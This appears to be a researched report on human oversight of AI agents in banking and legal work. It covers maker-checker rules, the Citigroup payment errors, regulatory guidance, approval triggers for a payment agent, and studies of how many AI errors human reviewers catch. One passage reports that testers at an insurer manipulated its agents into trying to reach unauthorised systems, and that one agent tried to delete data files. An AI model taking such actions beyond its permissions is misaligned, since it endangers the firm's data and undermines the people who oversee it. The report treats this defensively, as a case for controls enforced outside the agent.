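Using an agent can undermine the maker-checker rule without breaking it. If an employee tells an agent to prepare a payment and then approves it, the system records two logins, but only one person has been involved. The bank should count the employee who gave the instruction as the maker and ask someone else to approve the payment. A second agent isn't a good substitute for that person, particularly if it runs on the same model and reads the same documents.

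The checker also has to be able to tell what the transaction will do. Two errors at Citigroup, neither involving AI, show how hard that can be.

In August 2020, Citibank was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. The bank meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest but also sent them almost $900 million of its own money, which paid off the entire principal. According to Judge Jesse Furman's 2021 opinion in the resulting lawsuit, a contractor in India made the entry, a second contractor checked it, and a Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval. For technical reasons, they had to enter the loan as repaid and direct the principal to an internal account. The software kept the principal inside the bank only if the user filled in three fields, but all three people believed that filling in one was enough. An on-screen warning showed that money would leave the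 bank, but not how much.

Staff noticed the next day while reviewing the previous day's transactions. Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million. Furman ruled that they could, and an appeals court did not overturn his decision until September 2022.

In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that both the employee who made the entry and a second employee assigned to check it missed the error. The entry screen had filled in a row of zeros that the first employee should have deleted. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances about 90 minutes after the entry went through. The bank reversed the entry several hours later, and no money left the bank.

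The three people who approved the Revlon payment all misunderstood the software in the same way, so a fourth approver with the same training would probably have made the same mistake. It would have helped more to show the manager the expected payment of $7.8 million next to the $900 million about to leave the bank.

A simple upper limit in the software would have stopped the second error without any human judgement, because the amount was more than 30 times Citigroup's total assets.

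In both cases, someone found the error by looking at the results instead of the entry form. This is a good reason to have someone outside the payment team do the reconciliation quickly. Reconciliation can't replace approval before payment, though. Citigroup could undo a wrong entry in its own books within hours, but it needed two years of litigation to establish its right to money it had sent to other firms.

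Agents create a new version of the Revlon problem. An agent might fill in the form incorrectly and describe the payment as "interest payment to lenders, $7.8 million". An approver who reads only the description would see nothing wrong. The amount and the receiving account on the approval screen should therefore come from the payment system, not from the agent's description.

### Independent model validation

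Maker-checker tests one transaction at a time. In independent model validation, people who did not build a model test whether the bank should rely on it. SR 11-7, a 2011 letter from the US Federal Reserve that banks have long used as a standard, divides this work into three parts: examining whether the model's design and assumptions make sense, monitoring whether it still works as intended, and comparing its results with what actually happened. Validators need enough knowledge to find faults and enough standing in the bank to get them fixed.

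Validators could run the credit agent on 200 old loan applications that experienced analysts have already worked through, and look for patterns in its mistakes. If it leaves out leases in 30 of them, the bank has found a recurring mistake that a checker who sees one memo a day might take months to notice. The validators would need to repeat the test whenever the bank changes the agent's underlying model, instructions or tools.

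Newer US guidance, SR 26-2 of April 2026, doesn't cover generative or agentic AI, but regulators still expect banks to have suitable controls. A US bank therefore needs controls for its credit agent but can't simply apply SR 26-2.

### The Financial Stability Board's draft and final text

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates national financial authorities, published non-binding guidance as a draft in June 2026 and in final form on 15 October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the 12 practices in the final version, of which human oversight is the tenth.

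The FSB's draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes several forms of oversight. In one, a person approves every decision, which the FSB considers suitable where accuracy matters more than speed, as with a health insurance claim. In another, cases are escalated to a person, for example when the system has low confidence in its output. For highly autonomous systems such as agents, people may instead set limits on how much the system can do on its own. The FSB also lists ways to shut a system down and ways for customers to appeal, such as when a bank refuses a loan.

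For agents that make payments, the draft suggests human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value, which it doesn't specify. It also suggests keeping agents from using payment systems directly, so that a person has to carry out the transaction, and recording everything the agents do. The staff who monitor an AI system after launch should not be the ones who designed it.

In the final text, the FSB asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The draft had suggested human approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside an agent's original task, but as one of many options. The FSB now also calls more intensive oversight "critical" in higher-risk uses. It said it strengthened this part because of feedback, financial firms' growing interest in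 agents and the particular risks that agents pose.

The FSB also removed a suggestion that firms adapt their human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final text instead warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes another warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change when they get new tools or prompts.

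Approval triggers should account for updates to an agent. A bank may reasonably raise an employee's payment limit after a year without mistakes. But an agent's clean record counts for less after an update, so the bank should lower the agent's limit again until someone has retested the agent.

### UK, Singaporean and EU expectations

On 19 October 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services*. The FCA does not plan new rules and expects firms to apply the existing ones. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA wants meaningful human oversight rather than a box-ticking exercise, along with trained staff and clear routes for escalating problems. Some firms had introduced AI tools before working out how to govern them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate them or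 challenge decisions.

The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes one firm that had something close to an approval trigger. Its chatbot used a live list of signs that a customer might be vulnerable to flag people who might need a human adviser. The FCA also expects senior managers to be personally accountable for AI systems. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), a law firm analysis, concludes that parts of the guidance may be less relevant to a firm that gives AI limited autonomy and involves humans heavily, but that the FCA will probably expect more as autonomy increases.

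The FCA has said that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. A near-miss report could cover an event like Citigroup's $81 trillion entry if an AI agent had made it. Nobody outside the bank lost money, but other banks could have learned from the error to check for entry screens that fill in zeros.

In November the FCA followed this with a web page, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the regulator is most concerned about agents that go beyond giving information and move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. Companies offering such agents must work out which of these activities need FCA authorisation. The FCA and three other UK regulators had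 already said in October that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. Under the proposal, a financial institution would keep an inventory of its AI uses and rate each one by its possible impact, its complexity and the institution's reliance on it. Uses with higher ratings would get stronger controls, including human oversight. The agent that drafts the manufacturer's credit memo would rate lower on reliance if analysts rebuilt the main figures themselves than if the committee only read the memo.

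The EU's AI Act is the only one of these texts that makes human oversight of credit scoring a specific legal duty. It classes systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Article 14 requires the companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

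Article 14 would not cover the manufacturer's loan, because the borrower is a company. It also doesn't require maker-checker for credit, since its two-person rule applies only to certain systems that identify people by physical features such as faces. A bank could therefore satisfy this part of the law by giving one trained employee the power to override a personal credit score, provided the employee can really use that power.

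### How UK firms supervise their agents

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, is the best recent source on how much freedom firms allow their agents. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 answered the full survey. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 80% of those 105 had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2%, about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy.

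Firms were especially reluctant to let agents approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% expected agents to do these things, even counting planned systems. Most firms would therefore use an agent for the earlier stages of the manufacturer's loan and leave the payment to people.

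Supervision seems weaker after launch. Firms were more likely to have controls on data risks before deployment than to monitor and review a system once it was running. For the most important systems bought from outside, 81% relied on supplier assurances and contracts. A contract may determine who pays for an error, but the bank can't use it to detect that the agent has started to leave leases out of debt.

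The survey describes only the firms that answered, and the ten largest respondents accounted for 43% of all the AI systems reported. The share of firms with agents also varies greatly depending on who is surveyed. In Hong Kong, a survey of 20 large financial institutions and their 78 licensed affiliates found that 30% used agents and another 25% were running pilots, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查*. An international survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 52% of financial-sector respondents were using agents in some form, but more than half of these were only piloting them, according to Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). These shares are less informative than what firms allow agents to do without permission.

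None of these figures shows how often a person who supervises an agent finds its mistakes.

### Doubts about oversight and objections to strict rules

Regulators who ask for human oversight also doubt that it will always work. In its June draft, the FSB warned that agents might stray from a firm's intentions without staff noticing or being able to intervene quickly. According to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, the FSB also considered it impractical to monitor agents' decisions in real time as their use grows. If a bank's agents made 50,000 decisions a day, reviewing each for 30 seconds would take about 417 hours, or about 52 people working eight-hour days.

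One response is to have other AI systems do the monitoring. Some securities regulators are experimenting with this under the name "AI as a judge", according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. AI monitoring can widen coverage, but two models may miss the same errors. The FSB's draft leaves ultimate accountability with firms and individuals even where machines do most of the monitoring, so a manager could be accountable for a decision no person saw.

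Another risk is that people approve whatever the agent proposes. The FSB suggested investigating cases where staff consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changing them. This pattern is a useful warning but proves little by itself, because a reviewer who approves 500 payments in a row may not be checking them, or the agent may have made no mistakes.

In a July response to the FSB's draft, the financial industry group GFMA (2026) argued that the practices and case studies should not become prescriptive supervisory expectations. The concern is reasonable even though the text is voluntary. In *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden expects the practices to influence how supervisors work. For example, an examiner might ask a small lender why it has no dual authorisation for agents, even though its agent can only read documents.

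Hong Kong's securities regulator said that controls should match an application's permissions and potential impact, and that it would not require a person to approve every output or action. The disagreement is about how specific guidance should be. A fixed dollar threshold for all banks would be a poor rule, since a $1 million payment is routine at a large bank and could threaten a very small one. But "appropriate oversight" is too vague to program into a payment system. Each bank has to turn it into specific conditions, and it helps if the bank can explain how it chose them.

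### Approval triggers for one payment agent

Suppose the bank has an agent prepare payments on loans that a committee has already approved. The agent can draft a payment but can't release it. Separate payment software checks each draft against the conditions below. The amounts are invented, and a bank would set its own by weighing the likely losses against the cost of review.

| Condition | What happens | What the reviewer sees |
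|---|---|---|
| The amount, currency or recipient differs from the approved loan | The software blocks the payment, and loan staff correct the draft or get a new approval | The draft beside the committee's decision |
| The payment is over $50 million | The software blocks it until two senior managers authorise an exception | The reason for the exception and the cash the bank has available |
| The payment is $1 million or more, or brings the 24-hour total to one recipient to that level | Two people must approve | The total leaving the bank, both accounts and the purpose |
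| The recipient is new, or its account details changed in the last 30 days | One person calls the recipient, and a second approves | Old and new details, who requested the change, and a phone number from the bank's own records |
| The payment is over three times the largest earlier one to that recipient, or a required document is missing | One person must approve | The payment history or the list of missing documents |
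| The agent tries to use a tool, account or customer record outside its task | The software stops the agent and freezes its drafts until security staff have investigated | A log of what the agent did |
| None of these | The software releases the payment, and a person examines a random sample each week | The complete record of each sampled payment |

The conditions have to be enforced outside the agent. An instruction such as "ask before you pay more than $1 million" works only if the agent follows it. According to DIGIT, the FSB's final report describes how a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to reach unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. An agent that can't release money or change its own limits can do much less damage when something similar happens.

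If a payment meets several conditions, the strictest response applies. If nobody answers a request for approval, the payment stays on hold. Changing the limits also requires two people, so that an employee in a hurry can't temporarily raise the $1 million threshold alone.

The bank also has to estimate how many review requests the triggers will produce. Suppose the agent prepares 2,000 payments a month. Of these, 90 meet the $1 million condition, 60 go to new or changed accounts, and 20 meet both conditions, so 130 payments need two reviewers. Another 40 need one. That makes 300 reviews, or 50 hours of work at ten minutes each. If lowering the threshold to $100,000 meant that 700 more payments needed two reviewers, the bank would have to do another 1,400 reviews, which would take about 233 hours. The extra reviews might still prevent enough losses to justify their cost, but not if the same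 few people had to rush through them.

The $20 million payment for the manufacturer goes to the lender that made the older loan. The bank has never paid this lender, so the payment meets the new-recipient condition as well as the $1 million condition. An employee confirms the account by calling the lender on a number that did not come from the agent or the payment request. A colleague compares the amount and recipient with the committee's decision and gives the second approval. If the agent had added a zero, the software would have blocked the draft because $200 million does not match the approved loan. If it had split the payment into 25 parts of $800,000 and sent them on the same day, the 24-hour total would have triggered the approvals from the second part on.

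These triggers would not catch the most important error in the credit memo. If the committee had approved the original loan because the agent left out the leases, the payment would match the approved amount and go to the right account, and both approvers would be correct to release it.

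## How many errors do human reviewers find?

The two people who approve the manufacturer's $20 million payment, like a lawyer who checks the citations in a brief, help only if they notice errors. The cost rule for review therefore depends on the reviewer's detection rate. If software has already checked the work, the rule depends instead on the conditional detection rate, which counts only the errors the software missed. Researchers have measured the ordinary rate in several settings, mostly outside law and finance, but there is almost no direct evidence on the conditional rate.

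### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in 2025 or 2026 that directly measures how many errors human reviewers find after software checks, though one would not be hard to design. Researchers would plant known errors in AI-written briefs or credit memos, run the usual software checks, and count how many of the remaining errors practising lawyers or credit analysts found. Even simpler experiments, in which lawyers, accountants, auditors or analysts check AI output containing known errors without prior software checks, are very rare, if any exist.

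Williams (2026), who works at a New York appeals court, reaches a similar conclusion about law in *From Process to Evidence*. He divides the risk of an AI tool into how often it fails, how badly, and how likely someone is to catch the failure in time. The legal studies he examined measure how often particular products failed at one moment, but not how bad the failures were or how likely someone was to catch them. It is less certain whether finance has the same gap, because banks may test their own reviewers and keep the results private.

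The methods for such a test already exist. Williams mentions a review of more than fifty studies of "appropriate reliance" on generative AI, which means accepting its output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) gave machine-learning researchers an hour to find errors in a paper that an AI agent had written in their field. The paper contained 36 planted errors. Some researchers had help from an AI auditor, while others could use only ordinary search tools. Lawyers could be tested the same way on a brief with planted errors.

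Software also changes the mix of errors, which is another reason not to use an ordinary detection rate in place of a conditional one. In the test by Liu and colleagues, the GPT-5 agent missed 4.8% of misquotations, 16.8% of misrepresented holdings and 47.2% of wrong page references. Suppose a set of briefs contains 100 errors of each type, and a lawyer working alone would find 90% of the misquotations, 50% of the misrepresented holdings and 30% of the wrong page references. The lawyer's detection rate is 170 / 300, or 57%. After someone fixes the errors the agent found, about 69 remain, 47 of them wrong page references. The lawyer would find about 27 of the 69, or 39%. The lawyer is as careful as before, but most of the errors that are easy to find are gone. If the lawyer also tends to overlook the same individual errors as the agent, the rate will be even lower.

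### What law students left in their finished work

The closest evidence from legal work comes from a randomised trial that first circulated in 2025. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) compared upper-level law students working without AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview model, and with Vincent AI, a legal research tool that retrieves real sources. The trial involved 127 students from two US law schools and six realistic assignments, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). The researchers found 11 hallucinations in the work done with o1-preview and three in the work done with Vincent AI. They found four in the work done without AI, according to *Ready for Primetime* (2025), a press release from vLex, which sells Vincent AI.

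If every student completed all six assignments, a third of them under each condition, there was about one hallucination for every 23 assignments with o1-preview, every 64 without AI, and every 85 with Vincent AI. These counts don't give a detection rate, because they cover only the errors left in the finished work, not those the tools produced before the students edited it. The 11 hallucinations left in the o1-preview work would mean that students had removed 90% if the tool had produced 110, but only half if it had produced 22. The trial provides even less evidence about the conditional rate, because no software checked the work before the students did.

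The counts are also too small to support a firm ranking. vLex advertised that its tool, Vincent AI, led to "even fewer" hallucinations than humans working alone, but the difference is one hallucination. The summary of the published version says only that Vincent AI "avoids introducing more hallucinations". The gap between the two AI tools is more convincing, though if they were equally prone to hallucinations, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

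The students worked faster with AI on five of the six assignments, and their writing was clearer and better organised. The evidence that their work was more accurate was mixed. LawNext reports one exception, an improvement with o1-preview on an assignment about a single document the students were given. An AI's statements may be easier to check against one supplied text than against the whole of the law, but the trial didn't test that explanation.

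In another study, Armin Alimardani of the University of Wollongong in Australia used class exercises to teach students to verify AI output, then let them use AI for a report on driverless vehicles. He examined the work of the 28 students, out of 72, who agreed to take part. He writes in LSJ's *The siren's song of GenAI* that they rarely cited nonexistent sources. More often, they attributed a false claim to a real source. One student wrote that autonomous vehicles could remove up to nine out of ten cars in urban areas, but the source said this only about shared "TaxiBots" combined with high-capacity public transport in a mid-sized European city.

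Alimardani's own experience as a reviewer may be more informative than the students' results. He knew the subject and was reading critically, but he overlooked several of these errors on a normal reading. He found them only when he spent several hours on each assignment, comparing every claim with its source, which he says he would not have done without the study. The study has no comparison group, and he doesn't report what share of the errors he missed at first, so it can't be used to set a number for the cost rule. The peer-reviewed article, *Borderline disaster*, concludes that instruction and guided practice may not be enough.

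### People judging an AI that is usually right

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which the researchers knew in advance which of the AI's answers were wrong, so the share of errors that participants detected can be calculated. Most participants were not experts. Half of the questions were about contract law or the law of evidence, and the rest were about medicine or Lojban, an artificial language.

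In the first experiment, the researchers recruited 192 people online and gave each person four questions with two possible answers. For each question, participants guessed, questioned GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, for about seven minutes, and then gave a final answer. They had no other sources. The researchers had tested the model on the questions beforehand, and it had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly.

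People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after talking to the model. Had they simply accepted its original answers, they would have been right 75% of the time. The published figures imply roughly this breakdown of the 768 final answers:

| | AI's original answer was right (576) | AI's original answer was wrong (192) |
|---|---|---|
| Person's final answer was right | about 473 | 72 |
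| Person's final answer was wrong | about 103 | 120 |

The participants corrected 72 of the AI's 192 errors (37.5%). But they also failed to accept about 103 of its right answers, which is why they did worse than the AI alone.

The 37.5% figure overstates how well people detected the AI's errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model gave the right answer during the conversation, so the person only had to accept it. In another 12, the person had made a mistake, used outside knowledge or learned nothing useful from the model. In the remaining 40 cases, about 21% of the AI's errors, people either noticed a contradiction in the model's responses or used those responses to work out the answer.

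A reviewer this weak could still be worth paying. In the earlier loan-summary example, 5% of the summaries contained a serious error and each missed error cost $20,000. A reviewer who found 37.5% of these errors and wrongly questioned 18% of the correct summaries would prevent an average of $375 in losses per summary, at a cost of about $184. This assumes that wrongly questioning a summary leads only to a $200 recheck, whereas in the experiment nobody rechecked anything and the reviewer's mistake became the final answer.

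The second experiment gave people more time and access to the internet. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK, most of whom answered 48 questions over several weeks for $17.50 each. They made an initial guess, read an answer by GPT-4 with its reasoning, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew the AI was usually but not always right, and it was right on 75% of the questions. About half of the participants also received a list of points to research, written by the same AI.

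Participants' final answers were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it. Across roughly 5,000 rounds of research, they were about as accurate as if they had accepted all of the AI's answers. When the AI was wrong, the research on average made them more confident in its wrong answer. This was also true of later participants, who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. The research helped somewhat, since people moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, but it didn't correct most of the errors.

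Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%. Two scored 88% and 90%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two scored below 60%. Ten people are too few to show that researching a question before seeing the AI's answer is better, but the two high scores suggest that a diligent non-expert could find many of the right answers online.

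Neither experiment measured a conditional detection rate, because no software had removed errors first. The models are also old, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes on these questions. A lawyer checking a brief in a familiar field should do better than these participants. The results apply more directly to reviewers who know less about the subject than the AI seems to, such as a junior analyst checking a memo on an unfamiliar industry.

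### When does adding a person help?

The disappointing result in these two experiments is not unusual. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) statistically combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. According to Recchia and colleagues, this meta-analysis showed that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do worse than the better one alone when the task was to make a decision, and better when it was to create content. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no clear effect either way.

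A firm that has already decided to use AI may still benefit from a reviewer, because the combination can do worse than people alone and still do better than the AI alone. The meta-analysis's more useful finding is that the combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. It compared people, AI and the two together, so it doesn't show how many errors people would find after software had already looked for them.

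Recchia and colleagues found something similar when they reanalysed an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people working with an AI had done better than either alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one round of messages with the AI were less likely to be right. People with the AI may have done better partly because they answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the AI said. This strategy works only if the person knows things the AI does not. Banks and law firms therefore have a reason to choose reviewers for what they know about the borrower or the court, since general experience may add little that the AI lacks.

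### Older evidence from documents and spreadsheets

Lawyers began measuring the reliability of human review long before language models. In US litigation, each side must hand over documents relevant to the dispute, and teams of lawyers may have to sort millions of them. Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010) took 5,000 documents that lawyers had already sorted for a US Department of Justice request and had two new teams sort them again. Each new team marked as relevant only about half of the documents that the original lawyers had marked. This result measures agreement rather than how many errors reviewers find, because the original lawyers could also have been wrong. But such a large difference means that at least one of the reviews contained many errors.

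Grossman and Cormack (2011) compared purely manual review with review in which people used software to find and rank documents. A senior lawyer decided whether disputed documents were relevant. On average, manual reviewers found 59.3% of the relevant documents and those using software found 76.7%, although this difference could have been due to chance. The difference in false alarms was much clearer. Only 31.7% of the documents that manual reviewers marked as relevant were correct, compared with 84.7% for those using software. Cormack had worked on one of the software-assisted reviews.

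Williams explains why these figures don't transfer directly to AI-written documents. Document review covers a fixed collection, so researchers can estimate how many relevant documents it contains and what share a reviewer found. But nobody has a complete list of the authorities a brief should have cited.

Raymond Panko, an American researcher on human error, ran spreadsheet experiments that come closer to a credit analyst's work. In 1999 he asked students to inspect a spreadsheet that contained planted errors. Students working alone found about 63% of the errors, and groups of three found about 83%. If three people each found 63% and missed errors independently, they would find 95% between them (1 − 0.37³), so either the group members tended to miss the same errors or the groups left out some errors that a member had found. A bank that pays three analysts to check the same model shouldn't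 expect them to find 95% of its errors either. The students had no software to check the spreadsheet first, and a modern tool would probably have removed some of the easier errors, such as a formula that doesn't match those in neighbouring cells.

### Why reviewers miss errors

The explanation researchers discuss most is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. It is related to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits what one already believes. Recchia and colleagues suspect that their participants became more confident whenever any part of the AI's answer turned out to be true. An analyst checking the manufacturer's credit memo could make the same mistake. If the revenue, the interest payments and the name of the largest customer all match the filings, the analyst may also trust the debt figure, even though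 those matches are little evidence that it is correct and the agent left the leases out of it.

Mental workload makes automation bias worse, according to a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that Recchia and colleagues cite. Checking is tiring because reviewers mostly find nothing wrong, and they often do it close to a deadline. A trial from April 2026 gives some indication of what happens under time pressure. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who had commented on a draft of the study, reports that about 100 law students wrote a legal memo and then had 20 minutes to revise it with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many of the memos got slightly worse. Weaker students' work tended to improve with AI, while stronger students' work could suffer. Everyone revised with AI, so the trial can't separate the deadline's effect from the AI's. It also scored the memos' overall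 quality, not how many errors the students caught.

A low error rate can itself make errors easier to miss, because people who rarely find anything learn to stop looking sooner. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when 10% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

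If the same happens with documents, review becomes weaker where firms rely on it to catch what software missed. In the loan-summary example, software reduces the share of summaries with a serious error from 5% to 1%. The reviewer then has to find harder errors, with many more correct summaries for each faulty one. Better software could therefore lower the conditional detection rate while still reducing the total number of errors. However, Wolfe's participants looked at each image for only a few seconds, and an analyst who compares figures from a list may be less affected than one who simply reads. Lijo's AI reviewer also stopped checking when told that errors were rare, but because of a calculation rather than boredom.

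Some AI systems already have error rates in this range. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a study of AI-written medical summaries that found hallucinations in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. At those rates, a doctor who read 50 summaries in a day would encounter fewer than one hallucination on average, but 100,000 summaries would contain about 1,470 hallucinations and 3,450 omissions.

Fluent writing also makes errors harder to notice. Before AI, a badly written memo often signaled careless research, so a partner might check it more closely. AI removes this warning without necessarily improving the research. In the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, students' AI-assisted work was easier to read and largely free of typing errors, whether or not it was accurate. Alimardani proposes that people start out cautious and gradually stop checking as they keep reading polished text, which he calls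 "verification drift". This plausibly explains what his students did, but he didn't track how their checking changed over time.

Models also give high confidence ratings to wrong answers. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave three consumer AI services 60 problems in Indian contract law and asked them to rate their confidence from 1 to 10. Wrong answers rated 9 or higher made up 6.7% of ChatGPT's answers, 15.0% of Perplexity's and 31.7% of Meta AI's. A reviewer who checked only the answers with low ratings would have missed all of these errors. The prompt told the models to act as a senior judge and give a definite verdict, which may have raised the ratings.

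John and colleagues also surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had come across several fabricated citations rated how often they check citations at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had come across none. The researchers suggest that students start checking after a bad experience, but students who check more may also find more fabricated citations because they check more. The survey relied on students' own reports of how often they check and did not test whether they find errors when they do.

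Finally, a reviewer may check less carefully because someone else is also checking. *Flow-by-Flow* describes non-existent cases that got past both the lawyer who filed them and the trial court, and made-up references that got past the reviewers of papers at leading scientific conferences. The second review at Sullivan & Cromwell in the Prince Global Holdings case also failed. It is unclear whether the later reviewers in these examples were less careful for this reason, but the effect could be large. Two independent reviewers who each find 60% of errors leave 16%. If each relaxes and finds only 40%, they leave 36%, hardly better than the 40% that one careful reviewer leaves.

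### Do people add most on relevance, omission and judgement?

Many lawyers and bankers would say that software should check whether a case exists or a sum is right, and people should decide whether the case matters, what is missing and whether an assumption is reasonable. They have good reasons. The automated checks missed both the decision omitted from the lease paragraph and the leases omitted from the credit table's debt figure. People can also use knowledge from outside the document. A New York judge whom Williams cites, for example, has noticed that AI-written filings often ignore binding appeal court decisions.

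Lawyers also report finding misleading descriptions of cases by reading the cases themselves. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports interviews with US public defenders. One described asking commercial research tools questions such as whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tools would give a reasonable-sounding answer and cite a real case, but on reading the case, the lawyer would find that it didn't say what the tool claimed. Other public defenders said they found such errors harder to notice than fake citations. These interviews can include only the errors that lawyers eventually noticed.

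The evidence that people are good at these tasks is much weaker. The document reviewers in 2010 were judging relevance, and each new team agreed with only about half of the original selections. Williams expects human reviewers to catch fabricated citations but to struggle with misinterpretations and omissions. People's advantage may also shrink, since even o1-preview, a model from 2024, improved the depth of students' legal analysis on three of the six assignments in the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues.

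Human reviewers can still add the most corrections among the kinds of error they rarely catch, if software catches even fewer. Suppose a set of briefs contains 100 misquotations and 100 omitted decisions, and software finds 95 of the misquotations and none of the omissions. A lawyer who finds 90% of the five remaining misquotations adds four or five corrections, while one who finds only 20% of the omissions adds 20. That still leaves 80 omissions, so assigning this work to a person doesn't make the briefs safe. The 90% and 20% are invented, and nobody has measured the real figures.

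It is also unclear whether a person who only reads the brief would find any omissions. Williams argues that nothing in a document points to what is missing from it, so the only way to find an omission is to redo the AI's work. This may be too strict for an expert, who might remember an important decision and notice at once that it is missing. For example, the shop owner's lawyer might remember *Hale v. Irwin* from handling a lease dispute in the same court. A lawyer without that knowledge would have to repeat the search, which would use up some of the time the firm saved by using AI.

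## How can a review step be designed and tested?

A firm decides what its reviewers see, in what order and for how long, even though it can't stop them from getting tired or trusting fluent text. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, error detection depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. If an agent gives a credit analyst an extract without the lease table, the analyst can't see that the debt figure leaves out the leases. An analyst who has the table still needs to know that the bank counts leases as debt. Even then, the error can go uncorrected if the loan officer is free to ignore the analyst's objection.

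### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers may be less prone to automation bias if they have to think before they can accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think*, before chatbots were common. They recruited 199 people online, showed them pictures of meals, and asked which of about ten ingredients to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time.

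In the ordinary versions, the AI's suggestion appeared immediately, with an explanation. The researchers also designed three slower versions. Participants had to answer before seeing the suggestion in one, wait 30 seconds for it in another, and click a button to see it in the third.

| | No AI | Ordinary versions | Slower versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
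| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The slower versions more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those questions. Over all questions, the slower versions made no measurable difference. The three slower versions did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting. Participants tended to prefer versions that did less to stop them from following wrong suggestions. Reviewers whose firm lets them choose their own software could therefore pick the version that makes them check least.

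*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a similar rule for accountants. The software would hide the AI's output until the accountant recorded a conclusion, the main evidence for it and a confidence level. It is an open question whether this would reduce harmful reliance on AI or make accountants cling to a wrong first estimate.

A reviewer can work out a few important points before reading the AI's draft, though writing a whole brief first would be impractical. The credit analyst could calculate the debt ratio from the filings and list the main risks before opening the agent's memo. A lawyer could list the decisions the brief should cite.

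Another option is to hide the AI's answer from the first reviewer. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a person and an AI decide separately, and if they disagree, a second person makes the decision. This was more accurate than showing the AI's advice to one person. People who saw the advice were not good enough at telling right advice from wrong, and overall they relied on it too little. The method can't catch a mistake that the person and the AI both make. If both leave out the leases and get a ratio of 4.0, the second person isn't asked to review it.

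### Showing the evidence

Many AI tools now link their claims to sources. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle and colleagues (2026) tested a more detailed display. Their software splits an AI answer into separate claims, matches each one with evidence from the source papers, and lists relevant claims that the answer left out. Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA used it to edit a 300-word AI draft about Mars exploration. They edited another draft with an ordinary display, which showed the source text when they clicked on a highlighted sentence.

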